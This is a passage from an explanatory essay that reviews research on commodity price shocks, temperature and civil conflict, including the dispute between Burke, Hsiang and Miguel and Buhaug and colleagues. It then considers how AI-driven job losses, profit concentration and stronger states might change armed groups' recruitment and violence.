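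For minerals that people dig by hand, the two mechanisms work in opposite directions. Digging for diamonds in a riverbed employs many people, so higher prices should reduce violence. But diamonds are also easy to carry away and hard to guard. The small positive estimate suggests that theft matters slightly more than wages. Commercial mines had no clear effect, perhaps because rebels can't easily run one, but four estimates are too few to be confident.

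All these studies concern armed conflict within countries, so they compare different shocks, not different harms. Blair and colleagues combined studies of the onset, presence and intensity of conflict, and leaving out any one of these made little difference. This mildly supports using the same model for how civil conflicts start and how they grow. It doesn't show that oil prices affect a riot or a dispute between two navies in the same way.

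### Climate and a dispute about averages

Research on weather covers a wider range of violence. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Climate and Conflict*, combined 55 studies and estimated that when the temperature is one standard deviation above normal, violence between individuals, such as assault and murder, rises by 2.4%, and conflict between groups, such as riots and civil war, rises by 11.3%. At those rates, a place that normally has 100 assaults would have about 102, and a country that normally has a 2% chance of civil conflict in a year would have a chance of about 2.2%.

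This seems to be better evidence for a general theory than the research on prices, because the same shock makes very different kinds of violence more common, but the mechanisms could still differ. Heat may make people irritable within hours, which could explain a fight outside a bar. A civil war is more likely to involve a failed harvest and lost farm income. Officials could respond to that with food aid or crop insurance, but neither would prevent the bar fight.

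An earlier version of this analysis, published in 2013, estimated that an unusual rise in temperature or change in rainfall alters the risk of conflict between groups by 11.1%. *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014) objected to that estimate. The 26 critics included Goldstone, Hegre and Ciccone, whose work on forecasting and commodity prices bears on this subject.

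They first objected that the studies' data overlapped. Of 22 studies of modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. If studies share much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies, so the average was less certain than it appeared.

The critics also objected to how the analysis selected results. It left out studies that re-examined an earlier finding, including several that reached a different conclusion about rainfall and civil war. It also took only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect.

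A more basic objection, and the one that matters most for a single theory of escalation, is that the analysis combined very different outcomes and climate events. The outcomes ranged from land seizures without violence to urban riots and major civil wars. The climate events included heat waves, floods and the El Niño cycle, which changes the weather across much of the world. Buhaug and colleagues compared this to averaging the prices of apples and oranges, which is possible but may not produce a meaningful number.

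To see how much these choices mattered, Buhaug and colleagues repeated the analysis for civil conflicts alone, using all the main climate measures from each study and a one-period delay between weather and conflict. The median effect fell to 3.5%, and plausible effects ranged from large decreases to large increases. The delay ensures that the cause comes before the effect, but it would miss a riot that broke out during a heat wave. When they used immediate effects instead, the estimate was somewhat higher but still indistinguishable from zero. They did not consider their own average correct either, because the studies were still too different to combine.

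Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied the same year in *Reconciling climate–conflict meta-analyses*, arguing that the critics had misclassified studies and made coding and statistical errors. After correcting these, they got results close to their original ones, even under the critics' rules for choosing studies. Their 2015 analysis also used a method that allows the true effect to vary between studies.

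Some of the disagreement is about when an average effect is useful. Buhaug and colleagues point out that the supplement to the 2013 analysis gives a second, much wider range of effects, from −7.8% to 40.1%. The average could therefore be well above zero while the effect in a particular country was negative. An insurer with customers on every continent might reasonably use the average, but it is a weak guide for a government deciding whether to prepare for unrest in its own country after a hot summer.

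For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues questioned 11 experts, including Burke and Buhaug, who had disagreed about the size of the effect. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and their best estimates were that it had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk over the past century. They thought that poverty and weak government mattered much more, and they were least sure about how climate affects conflict.

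### Three ways AI could change the incentive to fight

AI could affect conflict like a fall in the price of coffee, a rise in the price of oil, or both. The following inferences come from research on prices and are not evidence about AI.

AI that replaces workers would lower wages or destroy jobs, as the coffee slump did. The opportunity-cost mechanism then predicts more recruits for armed groups, and Caprettini and Voth similarly found that threshing machines led to riots. But the mechanism only applies where an armed group is recruiting. A farm worker who loses a job in a country with an active rebellion may be able to join an armed group nearby, while an unemployed programmer in Toronto has none to join. If AI instead raised wages, for example by making less experienced workers more productive, the mechanism would predict fewer recruits.

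AI that concentrates profits looks more like oil, since a few firms could earn a lot while employing few people. Whether this would cause violence depends on how easily someone could take the profits. Rebels who seize a data centre would still need electricity, engineers and customers, so a data centre may be more like a commercial mine than a riverbed of diamonds. Rebels could instead extort money by threatening its power lines, as armed groups have done with other fixed and exposed property. Tax revenue may be a more tempting target. Armed groups in Colombia took public money as well as oil, and if a government collected most of its income from a few AI companies, people would have more to gain from seizing control of it.

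AI could also strengthen the state. Blair and colleagues describe a theory in which governments use the revenue from high commodity prices to deter opponents or buy them off. Better surveillance could similarly reduce rebellion by making it harder for rebels to steal or to hide afterwards.

The simple model shows how these changes could combine. It starts from the earlier example, with 100 fighters.

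| Change | Number of fighters |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Wages fall by a fifth | 156 |
| The income that fighters could steal rises by half | 225 |
| A stronger state halves the share they can capture | 25 |
| All three together | 88 |

Each change has a large effect by itself, but together they almost cancel out. A researcher who compared violence before and after AI arrived might find little difference and conclude that AI didn't matter. In a second country with a weaker police force, where the share that fighters could capture stayed the same, the other two changes would raise the number of fighters to about 352.

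The right remedy also depends on the channel. Income support replaces lost wages, but in this model it reduces recruitment only if people lose the payments when they join an armed group. Otherwise, it doesn't change the choice between working and fighting. Support for displaced workers would also do little about concentrated profits. Stricter control over public money would probably help more with those.

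This reasoning hardly applies to trade wars or naval crises. A government's ability to ban chip exports doesn't depend on how cheaply it can recruit fighters, and a naval captain doesn't decide whether to fight by comparing a wage with a share of the spoils. Large AI profits might make governments more willing to fight over the technology, but that would involve the balance of power between states, which the research on commodity prices does not cover.

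### Fewer fighters and better weapons

Even for civil conflict, the comparison with prices has a serious weakness. The price of coffee changes what people earn but doesn't directly change how they fight, whereas AI could change both. If software let one person control ten drones, an armed group could do more damage with fewer members, and the number of recruits would no longer be a good measure of danger. Wages would also matter less, since a group that needs only 20 skilled people can afford to pay them well even when jobs are plentiful. The coffee result comes from a war in which armed groups needed thousands of rural workers.

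AI also changes what people believe. A fabricated video can draw someone into a crowd without making them poorer, so research on prices can't test this risk.

These studies also can't measure the total amount of violence, because difference-in-differences only compares places with each other. If a coffee slump drew 50 fighters into coffee areas from other parts of the country, those areas would become more violent and the others more peaceful, and the method would show an increase even if the national total stayed the same. With AI, the opposite mistake is more likely. If cheap drones raised the danger equally in every district, the method would show no effect, because there would be no unaffected district for comparison.

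Coffee prices also recover. In Colombia, the gap in violence between coffee areas and other areas began to close in 2003, when the price started to rise again. Workers replaced by software may not get their old jobs back, so the effect on violence could last longer, though it could also fade as people move away or learn other work.

A closer comparison would need an AI shock that affects some places much more than others. Researchers could, for example, count each city's call-centre jobs before companies adopt a system that can do the work, then compare how unrest changes in cities with many such jobs and cities with few. They would also need to record how people organised and what weapons they used, because an increase in violence could come from lost wages, cheaper drones or false stories.
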